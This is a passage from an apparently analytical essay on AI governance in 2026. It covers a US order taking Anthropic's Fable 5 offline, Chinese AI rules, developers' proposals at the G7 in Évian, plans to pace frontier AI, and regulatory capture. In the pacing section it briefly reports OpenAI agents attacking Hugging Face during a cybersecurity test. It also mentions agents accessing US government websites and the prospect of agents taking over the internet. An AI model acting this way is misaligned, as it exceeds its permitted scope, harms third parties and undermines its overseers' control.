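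The settlement also affected users abroad. To meet the government's concern, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. Anthropic could have tried to vary the filter by country, but it announced no exception for foreign users when it restored the model worldwide. A French programmer may therefore run into a restriction that Anthropic worked out with officials in Washington. That part of the episode resembles the Brussels Effect, because the company kept one version for everyone.

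### China as the second home state

China's main rules for its own developers concern what AI services tell the Chinese public. In practice, the Interim Measures of 2023 require providers of most public chatbots to undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

The national cybersecurity standards committee published guidance on testing in February 2024. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination, and the theft of trade secrets. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also keeps one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a provider can't pass by making the model refuse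 everything.

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Where the content might mislead people, they must add a notice that users can see or hear. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside its contents, to identify the service that produced it.

These duties mostly do not apply when someone abroad downloads a model's weights. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a German company downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them for German customers, it does not have to register or pass the Chinese assessment. The weights also do not include the hidden labels, which are added by the software around the model.

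However, some effects of Chinese law can remain in a model's weights when it is used abroad. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, foreign copies will also refuse them unless someone changes the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered questions the original avoided. Siegmann and Anderljung's argument that duties on training spread easily therefore holds only while the developer controls the model.

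China also has export powers. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. It could restrict the release of model weights in the same way, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. The US government could end access to Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic ran the service, while thousands of separate owners may hold copies of an open-weight Chinese model. Reddie notes that open-weight models have escaped American export restrictions too, since nobody can practically contain them after publication. A home state's hold is therefore much stronger over models that a developer keeps on its own servers.

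Chinese developers also depend on the US government for access to advanced chips. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre operator in Malaysia that wants these chips must now investigate who owns its customers. The bureau also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. It warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

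This matches Farrell and Newman's chokepoint more closely than the Fable 5 order does, because advanced chips have few substitutes. But it counts against the claim that the home state always has the strongest hold. China decides what DeepSeek may offer the Chinese public, while the United States has considerable influence over how much computing power DeepSeek can use to train its next model.

### How durable the hold is

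The June order lasted 18 days, which critics could take as a sign of weakness. Rozenshtein observed that the government had its own reason to settle quickly, since a long ban on a leading model could damage confidence in the American AI industry. A government will probably rarely use a power if doing so always hurts its own companies.

But the order may have ended quickly because it worked. The government got a new filter and a list of promises. It is unclear how much of this resulted from the order, because Anthropic described its commitments as partly a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. The government's influence also outlasted the licence requirement. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other organisations, including foreign ones, could use Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week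 government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

A more serious objection is that the order depended on official discretion instead of settled law. A developer can plan for the AI Act years in advance, but it can't design a product around an order that arrives without warning, though it can try to stay on good terms with the officials who might issue the next one. Discretion also makes it hard to tell a security decision from a political one. The government was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military use, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. These problems don't weaken the home state's hold in the short term, but they mean that the June order created no general standard that other developers could follow or other governments could copy.

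The Commerce Department once had a more general rule, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list. The department never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, but formally removed it only in November 2026.

The longer-term objection is that governments which fear being cut off will try to leave the network or build their own, as Farrell and Newman warned. When the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains in 2018, China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Farrell and Newman thought the greatest risk to American power was that allies would do the same, because allies depend more on American networks and are better able to build replacements.

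Some allies had already started. Canada announced a C$2 billion programme for domestic AI computing in 2024, and in 2025 it agreed to explore using models from the Canadian developer Cohere in government. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that great powers were using economic integration as a weapon. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. Farrell discussed the speech the next month in an interview titled *The Most Important Foreign Policy Speech in Years*.

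All of these efforts began before the Fable 5 order, but the order gave their supporters a concrete example. Canadian and European users had lost a commercial product overnight because of a concern unrelated to their own conduct, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Both models were still offline when the G7 leaders met in Évian the following week, an occasion for new proposals on international AI rules.

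Replacing an American model is easier than replacing the whole supply chain. During the ban, a European company could switch to another American model, to one from the French developer Mistral, or to a Chinese model that it ran itself. By Anthropic's own account, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software faults that had prompted the order. But these substitutes were less capable overall, and switching to another American model left the company dependent on the same government. If European and Canadian developers build competitive models, Washington will not be able to switch those off, but it could still restrict the American-designed chips on which these developers largely train their models.

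## The view that developers should help write international rules

On 17 June 2026, five days after the US government cut foreign users off from Fable 5, the heads of the leading American developers had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian and asked for common international rules on frontier AI. They think developers should help governments write those rules. This differs from self-regulation, in which the companies would also judge their own compliance. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as telling the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

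### What developers say they can contribute

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out the fullest version of the case earlier that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which a government agency can keep on the ground until they pass technical tests. He wants outside testers to examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

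One reason to involve developers is that they see a model's abilities before anyone else can use it, while a government that waits for the public release learns about them late. Amodei gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cyber abilities, in his view, showed that AI had become a matter of national strategy.

Another reason is that regulators often lack the information to write good rules. Amodei cites Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. He writes that when a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, it can spend nearly all its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter little, while the requirements omit some of the largest risks. A company can rewrite its policy, but a legislature takes years to amend a law. He says this is why Anthropic asked only for transparency laws until 2026, when the dangers became clear enough to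 target.

This is a good argument for consulting developers, but it doesn't show that they should draft the rules. Developers also don't always see problems first. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that OpenAI's agents accessed the websites of two US government bodies mid-year, and that the company confirmed this only in late September.

The developers' third argument is that a shared standard would prevent a race among developers and a patchwork of national laws. A developer that spends three months testing a model loses customers to a rival that spends one, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer to slow down. A rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. Under a patchwork of laws, a developer has to satisfy different tests in different countries. Amodei expects compatible rules to work better and burden companies less, and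 Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that he urged the G7 leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

However, the two problems need different solutions. Even a very weak common standard would end the patchwork, but only a demanding one would slow a race. A company that mainly wanted lower costs could therefore sincerely support international rules and still oppose strict ones.

Developers also warn that authoritarian governments might write the rules instead. In a paper on competition with China, Anthropic describes a future in which the United States has lost its lead and these governments shape the norms for AI.

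### What the executives asked for in Évian

The lunch was closed to the press, so most of what is public comes from unnamed sources and excerpts that OpenAI released. According to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026), two people told CNBC that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted members to cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and against cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and that he wanted to exclude China. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes Hassabis asking for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies.

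Reports differ on whether Altman called for a US-led coalition. PYMNTS attributes the call to Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, but it quotes Altman as asking for "an international forum for discussion" that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. Constantin credits the coalition to Amodei and Hassabis alone. Axios, which confirmed remarks by all three, found that they agreed on a looser idea, that Western powers should work together so that democracies stay ahead in AI. Most likely, Altman asked for a forum in June and did not say who should lead it.

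OpenAI's position soon moved closer to the others'. By mid-July, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each published a plan that put the United States in charge, according to *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). On 21 September, during the week of the UN General Assembly, OpenAI called for a US-led global coalition on AI safety, according to *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026).

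The lunch produced some support but no binding commitment. CNBC's sources said that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead on standards, though he declined to comment publicly. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, saw a "coalescing" around a forum, which his company had asked for. Victor Riparbelli of the British company Synthesia thought standards were the most realistic thing to agree on. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, was "very wary" of letting Washington lead. According to Newsday (2026), the French president, Emmanuel Macron, made the more modest request that national agencies first cooperate on security and cybersecurity.

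### Five companies, five plans

The executives used similar language in Évian, but their positions differed greatly. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five American companies. The table combines the paper's findings with Amodei's essays and the remarks in Évian. "None listed" means the paper's summary gives no position.

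| Company | Who would test models | Who could block a release | Role of other countries | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises | A government agency, for four listed dangers | Join a coalition of democracies with compatible rules | Deny it advanced chips, but seek an agreement on slowing AI development |
| OpenAI | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, plus independent auditors | Not specified | Take part in an international forum on testing; later, a US-led coalition | None listed |
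| Google | Developers certify their own models; audit firms check them once a year | No agency would have a general power to block | Cooperate with a US-led standards body | None listed, though Hassabis spoke only of democracies |
| Microsoft (2023) | Outside testers, as part of a licensing scheme | A new regulator, by refusing a licence | None listed | None listed |
| Meta | No outside audits; the US government gets partly trained models and technical staff | Nobody: Meta rejects review before release | Not addressed | None listed |

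The companies disagree most about who could stop a release. Anthropic would give that power to an agency. Google proposes a new organisation that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Developers would certify to this organisation that a much more capable model was ready. Auditors would at first check whether the company had followed its own stated process, so a company with a weak process could pass. Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month". Microsoft's licensing plan is the strictest as written, but it dates from 2023 and may not reflect what the company would accept now.

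The executives also ask for more in their essays than some of their companies do in policy papers, and a promise to accept regulation is hard to evaluate until a company has to support a particular text. In July, Constantin found that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted independent testing before release and a body that could restrict access to dangerous models. But Google's paper relies on self-certification, and Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI's agenda does not address whether CAISI could halt a release. An Anthropic draft bill that Politico published in October would have made it harder to block a model than Amodei's essay suggests.

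Four of the five plans, those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, give the central role to an American body. If other democracies adopted a standard built on these plans, they would gain some say over the tests, but the US government would still be the one with access to the models. The plans would therefore increase the home state's power over developers.

### From testing models to slowing them down

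In September, Amodei went further and proposed limiting how fast AI improves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. Second, in July a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

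He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

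The second step may conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. A joint promise to train weaker models could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also took their warnings to the United Nations. *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), an Associated Press report in Hürriyet Daily News, describes the companies arguing for regulation and independent testing in speeches there, as well as in essays and social media posts. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies also signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international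 coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

On 30 November both companies became more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with a "speed limit", a waiting period before a developer could use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a version itself, but Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that its wait is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Anthropic also said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 fits the developers' argument about races, since a company that waits alone bears all the disadvantage of waiting. It also shows that a voluntary measure may fall far short of the rule its author recommends.

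Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the company's proposal the same day. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so a lower number is better.

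Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its model this way.

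The exchange supports the claim that regulators need developers' knowledge, because few outsiders have the data to test such a measure. It also gives a reason for caution about developers' advice, because the choice of measure determines whose model reaches the limit first, and every developer with the expertise to advise on that choice has a stake in it.

### A standard or a cartel

Cohere, a Canadian developer, objects to who would write the rules. In its essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, chief executive Aidan Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but says a few dominant Silicon Valley companies are using fear to get an exemption from competition law. He says the exemption would let them set the safety standards and the speed of progress for everyone else, an arrangement he calls a cartel. Gomez had attended the lunch in Évian, and he published the essay in September, the same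 weekend as Amodei's proposal to slow down.

Gomez compares the proposals with credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on capital. It gave three firms official status but published no criteria for others to obtain it. Bond issuers paid the firms for their ratings. By Gomez's account there were still only three firms 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In Europe in 1985, he adds, carmakers won an exemption from competition rules by arguing that safety required them to control who could sell and service their cars.

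The rating agencies are a fair warning about the part of Amodei's plan in which the government would authorise private testers, but a law could correct both faults in the comparison. Bond issuers could choose an agency that was likely to be generous. Anthropic's framework would assign testers to companies at random, and Pielemeier and colleagues found that it had the most detailed safeguards for testers' independence of the five plans. Congress could also let new firms enter by publishing the criteria for becoming a tester. These corrections don't address Gomez's complaint about pacing, since an agreement to slow down could protect the companies that are already ahead.

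Gomez also has commercial interests, because Cohere competes with the American developers and sells to banks and governments that want an alternative to them. The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reported his argument as one against self-regulation. That criticism applies more to Google's self-certification than to Anthropic's plan, which would give a government agency the final decision on a release.

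Amodei supports his first step by pointing to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited by a company have no such backing. Karpf's objection is right about Anthropic's voluntary commitment, but Amodei also asks governments to make the step compulsory, and his November outline includes it among the principles for a law. If Congress passed such a law, the comparison with banking would be much closer. Critics who think companies would weaken the law before it passed make a broader claim, that the industry is capturing its regulators.

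### Countries that would receive the rules

The Fable 5 order had given European governments a reason for doubt. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, quotes Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE, who said the episode showed that Europe and Canada could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position". The European Commission had presented plans that month to build up European AI. Washington would lead the proposed coalition, and the other members would depend on it for access.

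Carney pursued both aims. On his way to the summit he said the order showed a need to "build out and diversify", and Canada had just announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. This is consistent with supporting American leadership on standards, because a country that will depend on American models for some years benefits from a say in how the US tests them and can build a substitute during that time.

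Some partner countries, including South Korea, joined the G7 for the lunch, but most countries did not attend. Most governments without a frontier developer would receive the coalition's rules without having helped to write them. Four days before the lunch, Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, pointed out that Amodei's June essay mentions the developing world only as a recipient of benefits. Yet many poorer countries have weak cyber defences and hospitals with little spare capacity, so an AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic could hurt them badly.

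Ryan argues that a closed coalition could not verify what happens outside its membership, and that countries with no part in making its rules would have little reason to respect them. He contrasts it with nuclear arms control, where the treaty and inspection agency included rivals. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, with the most exposed countries helping to set the standards. He also wants a widely representative body to certify the most dangerous systems.

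The two objections apply to different countries. Verification matters most where companies train frontier models, mainly in the United States and China. A coalition would lose a great deal of knowledge about frontier training by leaving out China, but little by leaving out Kenya. Excluding Kenya raises concerns about fairness and later cooperation, for instance if criminals there misuse a model that anyone can download. Ryan's history also suggests that a broad agreement would be hard to reach. He recalls that in 2001, after a decade of work, the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons.

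Amodei's coalition would begin with democracies and gradually admit any country that met its standards, and each member would keep authority over its own affairs. He would like the whole world to join eventually. But a country that joined late would be accepting standards the founders had already written, and until then it could lose access to advanced chips. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes taking the decision away from both companies and governments and giving it to a citizens' assembly that represents the whole world's population. This would answer the complaint about exclusion more fully than Ryan's plan, but the assembly would still need governments to enforce its decisions.

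### Accepting the offer on different terms

Brookings suggested on 1 July that the G7 take up the executives' proposal but change it. It wants governments and civil society groups to help the companies write the standards, and it wants the standards to be enforceable. They would cover technical safety and other issues, such as whether dominant companies give smaller developers fair access to models and computing power. The companies had mainly offered to solve their own problem of conflicting national rules, and Brookings wants governments to ask for something in return. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which says donations do not influence its findings.

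Its models come from finance. In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force, which writes standards against money laundering. A country that ignores them risks being blacklisted, which makes foreign banks reluctant to deal with it. The Basel Committee writes capital standards for banks, and national regulators enforce them. Central bank governors founded the committee in 1974, although Brookings says the G7 created it after the 2008 crisis. Its best-known standards, Basel III, did follow that crisis.

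Both examples show that an international standard can have force without a treaty if governments can withhold something from those who don't comply. Under the Basel arrangement, banks deal with a national regulator that can fine them. The AI equivalent would be a common testing standard that Congress, the EU and other legislatures each wrote into law. The Financial Action Task Force is a less comfortable precedent, because its blacklist includes countries that had no part in writing its standards. If the G7 copied it for AI, the rules would be easier to enforce, but Ryan's complaint about legitimacy would be stronger.

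### What governments have agreed so far

The US government's main agreement with the companies took the opposite approach to the Brookings proposal. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Görgen reports that it was only "morally binding". It recommended internal controls, left audits to the companies' own boards, and named no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Amodei welcomed it because it encouraged other developers to take steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Görgen saw the president endorsing self-regulation while governments in the global South took no part.

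The United States also began talking to China, which Amodei's coalition would exclude. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke afterwards of an agreement on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements.

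Developers and outside groups had asked for talks of this kind. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged both governments to use the September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research. It is not known whether any of this advice influenced the two presidents. So far the talks have created no new duties for developers. Countries without frontier developers took no part in the talks or in the lunch at Évian.

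Amodei's own policy on China makes a stronger agreement difficult. He wants to slow AI development jointly with China but also to deny China advanced chips, because he thinks the American lead gives democracies time to be careful. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, replies that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that limits both sides. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that making advanced AI safe could take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead would last, so a slowdown by democracies alone would not be enough.

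In November, the United States pursued both of Amodei's aims. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, and Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in Shenzhen.

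## The view that companies are capturing their regulators

Economists have long been suspicious of companies that offer to help write their own rules, as AI developers do. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. His article has become the standard source for the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. Fifty years later, an essay in ProMarket called his claim that industries obtain such regulation "as a rule" an exaggeration.

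Governments can ban or require actions and take or give money, so they can help or harm any industry. Stigler thought companies would seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, curbs on substitute products and help in fixing prices. They often succeed because a few companies gain a lot while many customers each lose a little. Suppose a rule protects five companies from competition and raises prices by $2 a year for each of 100 million customers. Together, the customers lose $200 million a year, and each company gains $40 million. Each company therefore has good reason to pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while a customer losing $2 has little reason to fight it.

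Stigler was mostly thinking of rules that keep rivals out. Later scholars also count weak rules and unenforced laws as capture, so the accusation can mean opposite things. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who calls the American developers' safety proposals a cartel, fears rules that would favour those developers over their competitors, while most other critics of the industry fear rules that are too lenient on all companies. Either kind of rule could affect people abroad if the law spreads.

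### From lobbying to capture

Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials. It becomes influence if it changes what they do, and capture only if the change serves the company at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it both goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. The Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss use a stricter definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes. Their definition requires a consistent or repeated shift away from the public interest, brought about "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

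The White House order of June 2026 on advanced models cut the government's early access to a model from the 90 days in a May draft to 30, closer to what some industry officials wanted. This looks like the result of lobbying. To show that it was capture, a critic would need evidence, perhaps from records of meetings, that officials would otherwise have kept the 90 days. The critic would also have to show that 90 days would have served the public better, even though a longer wait delays the use of the same models in cyber defence.

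People disagree about what the public interest requires of AI regulation. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for it, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that capture runs from weak to strong, and that researchers could use the aims legislators wrote into statutes as a benchmark. But the United States has no general statute on frontier models. The stated purpose of the EU's AI Act is both to promote the uptake of AI and to protect health, safety and rights, so a company and its critics can each cite a different part of it.

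It is also hard to establish that a company's influence caused a rule, because officials may adopt a rule the company likes after reaching the same view themselves. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warn that scholars struggle to demonstrate capture, even though generations of research have found correlations between official decisions and outside interests.

### What experts and news reports describe

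Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most worked in universities, research organisations, think tanks or advocacy groups, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 | What companies do |
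|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influence which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials, hold dinners and briefings, lobby through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research, or supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about their models and publicise flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical skill and famous executives |
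| Media capture | 7 | Influence the news coverage that reaches officials |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. The majority feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought legal barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars.

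These interviews help identify channels, but their numbers count only how many experts thought a channel important after seeing a list, not how often it changed a law. The interviews also took place before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied and before California and New York passed their frontier laws.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, including lobbying, bribery and exaggerating what a technology can do, and searched 100 news articles for them. They picked 25 articles at random from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then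 settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances in total, and none in 11 of the Reuters stories.

The study is good evidence that journalists have reported a wide range of tactics, and it gives some idea of the arguments that accompany them. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

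A sample of news stories can't show how common each tactic is. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories, although both sets concern the same industry. The forum articles came from people already discussing capture, while Reuters mostly reported events, and journalists can report a private meeting only if they hear about it. The researchers also kept only Reuters headlines that contained certain words, many of them company names such as Nvidia and OpenAI, which favoured stories about companies.

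An instance of one of these mechanisms is also not a case of capture. For example, one of the most frequent labels on the list is disregarding existing laws. A company that ignores copyright law has broken a rule rather than obtained one, perhaps because it could not get the law changed. Birhane and colleagues state in the paper that they did not measure how far capture occurs or what causes it. They are less cautious in their shorter public summary, where they describe a growing threat to the rule of law.

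### Technical knowledge as a source of influence

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use safety work itself to avoid binding rules. One of its examples is testing for dangerous capabilities. In its safety framework, a developer presents these tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs more protection, but when legislators propose compulsory safety measures, the developer says the science of testing is too young. OpenAI called testing practices "nascent" in 2023. In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote about a California safety bill that the immaturity of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and companies then invest in improving the science while the voluntary framework remains in place.

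The two statements are compatible, since a test can be good enough to make a company cautious but too unreliable to justify a fine. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless. They infer the effect on regulation mainly from what companies wrote, and they do not show that any particular law would otherwise have been stricter. The companies' later conduct is a better guide to whether "nascent" was an honest description or an excuse. By June 2026 Amodei was asking for compulsory tests for four dangers, which supports the view that Anthropic was being honest. By then, however, the United States had gone two more years without a federal testing law.

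Companies might also give regulators more technical material than the regulators can check, which scholars call information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. US agencies generally have to invite and consider such comments before issuing a binding rule.

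The results were nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. A business comment of typical length cited about 4 sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly 10. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Over half of all citations to a commenter's own work came from 38 commenters. Only 10 of them were businesses, and 13 were civil society groups.

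This counts against one form of capture, in which companies dominate the public record with their own research. Companies could still influence officials privately. A developer can share its most valuable information, such as unpublished test results, in a meeting, and that information would not appear as a citation. Tran and colleagues could not tell whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the proposals had not led to rules. The research they cite from other fields is mixed. Work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses influenced final rules more than other commenters did, but in Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

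### How companies can set the agenda

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. A company that succeeds at it keeps unwanted rules from being proposed, so it does not have to defeat them.

On this view, capture begins with the choice of which risks to discuss. Legislators have little time, and companies offer them workshops and briefings on the main harms of AI. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the focus on generated text and images had allowed police, military and surveillance uses to escape attention. Companies can also choose how to measure a harm. The same researcher complained that they treat demographic variety in generated images as the main test of AI ethics, when it is a tiny part of the problem. Warnings about catastrophe are harder to judge. Amodei's four dangers do not include job losses or copyright, and leaving them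 out would suit a company that is criticized over both. But he may think that cyberattacks and biological weapons are worse, and scientists outside the industry also worry about them.

An expert at a technical research organisation told Wei and colleagues that some executives dismiss outside experts as out of date and say that only the people who build AI understand it. If officials accept this when deciding whom to consult, they will treat labour lawyers and patients' groups as amateurs, even on questions about work or health. The debate can then shift to technical details, on which companies hold most of the data. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

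Witnesses can also narrow the solutions that lawmakers consider. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the US Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 and found that industry participants often presented the development of AI as unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the "genie is already out of the bottle" and that anyone could send AI software anywhere in the world at the press of a button. In Leach's account, this view led Senator Richard Blumenthal to conclude that Congress would not pass a law to slow AI down. Blumenthal may have had other reasons, and the senators also heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two scientists who had called for a pause. Dally was only partly right, since a government order later took Fable 5 offline.

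Rivalry with China provides an argument against almost any rule that reaches the agenda. The argument is that the country that leads in AI will be more powerful and that rules slow developers down, so each new rule helps China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and quotes OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the US government, which warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

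Abiri disputes every step. He argues that leads in AI don't last, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also says that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that a race without safeguards gives adversaries more dangerous tools. These are good reasons to doubt a general case for deregulation, but they are less decisive against a specific complaint, such as that one badly designed test would delay every release by months and catch nothing.

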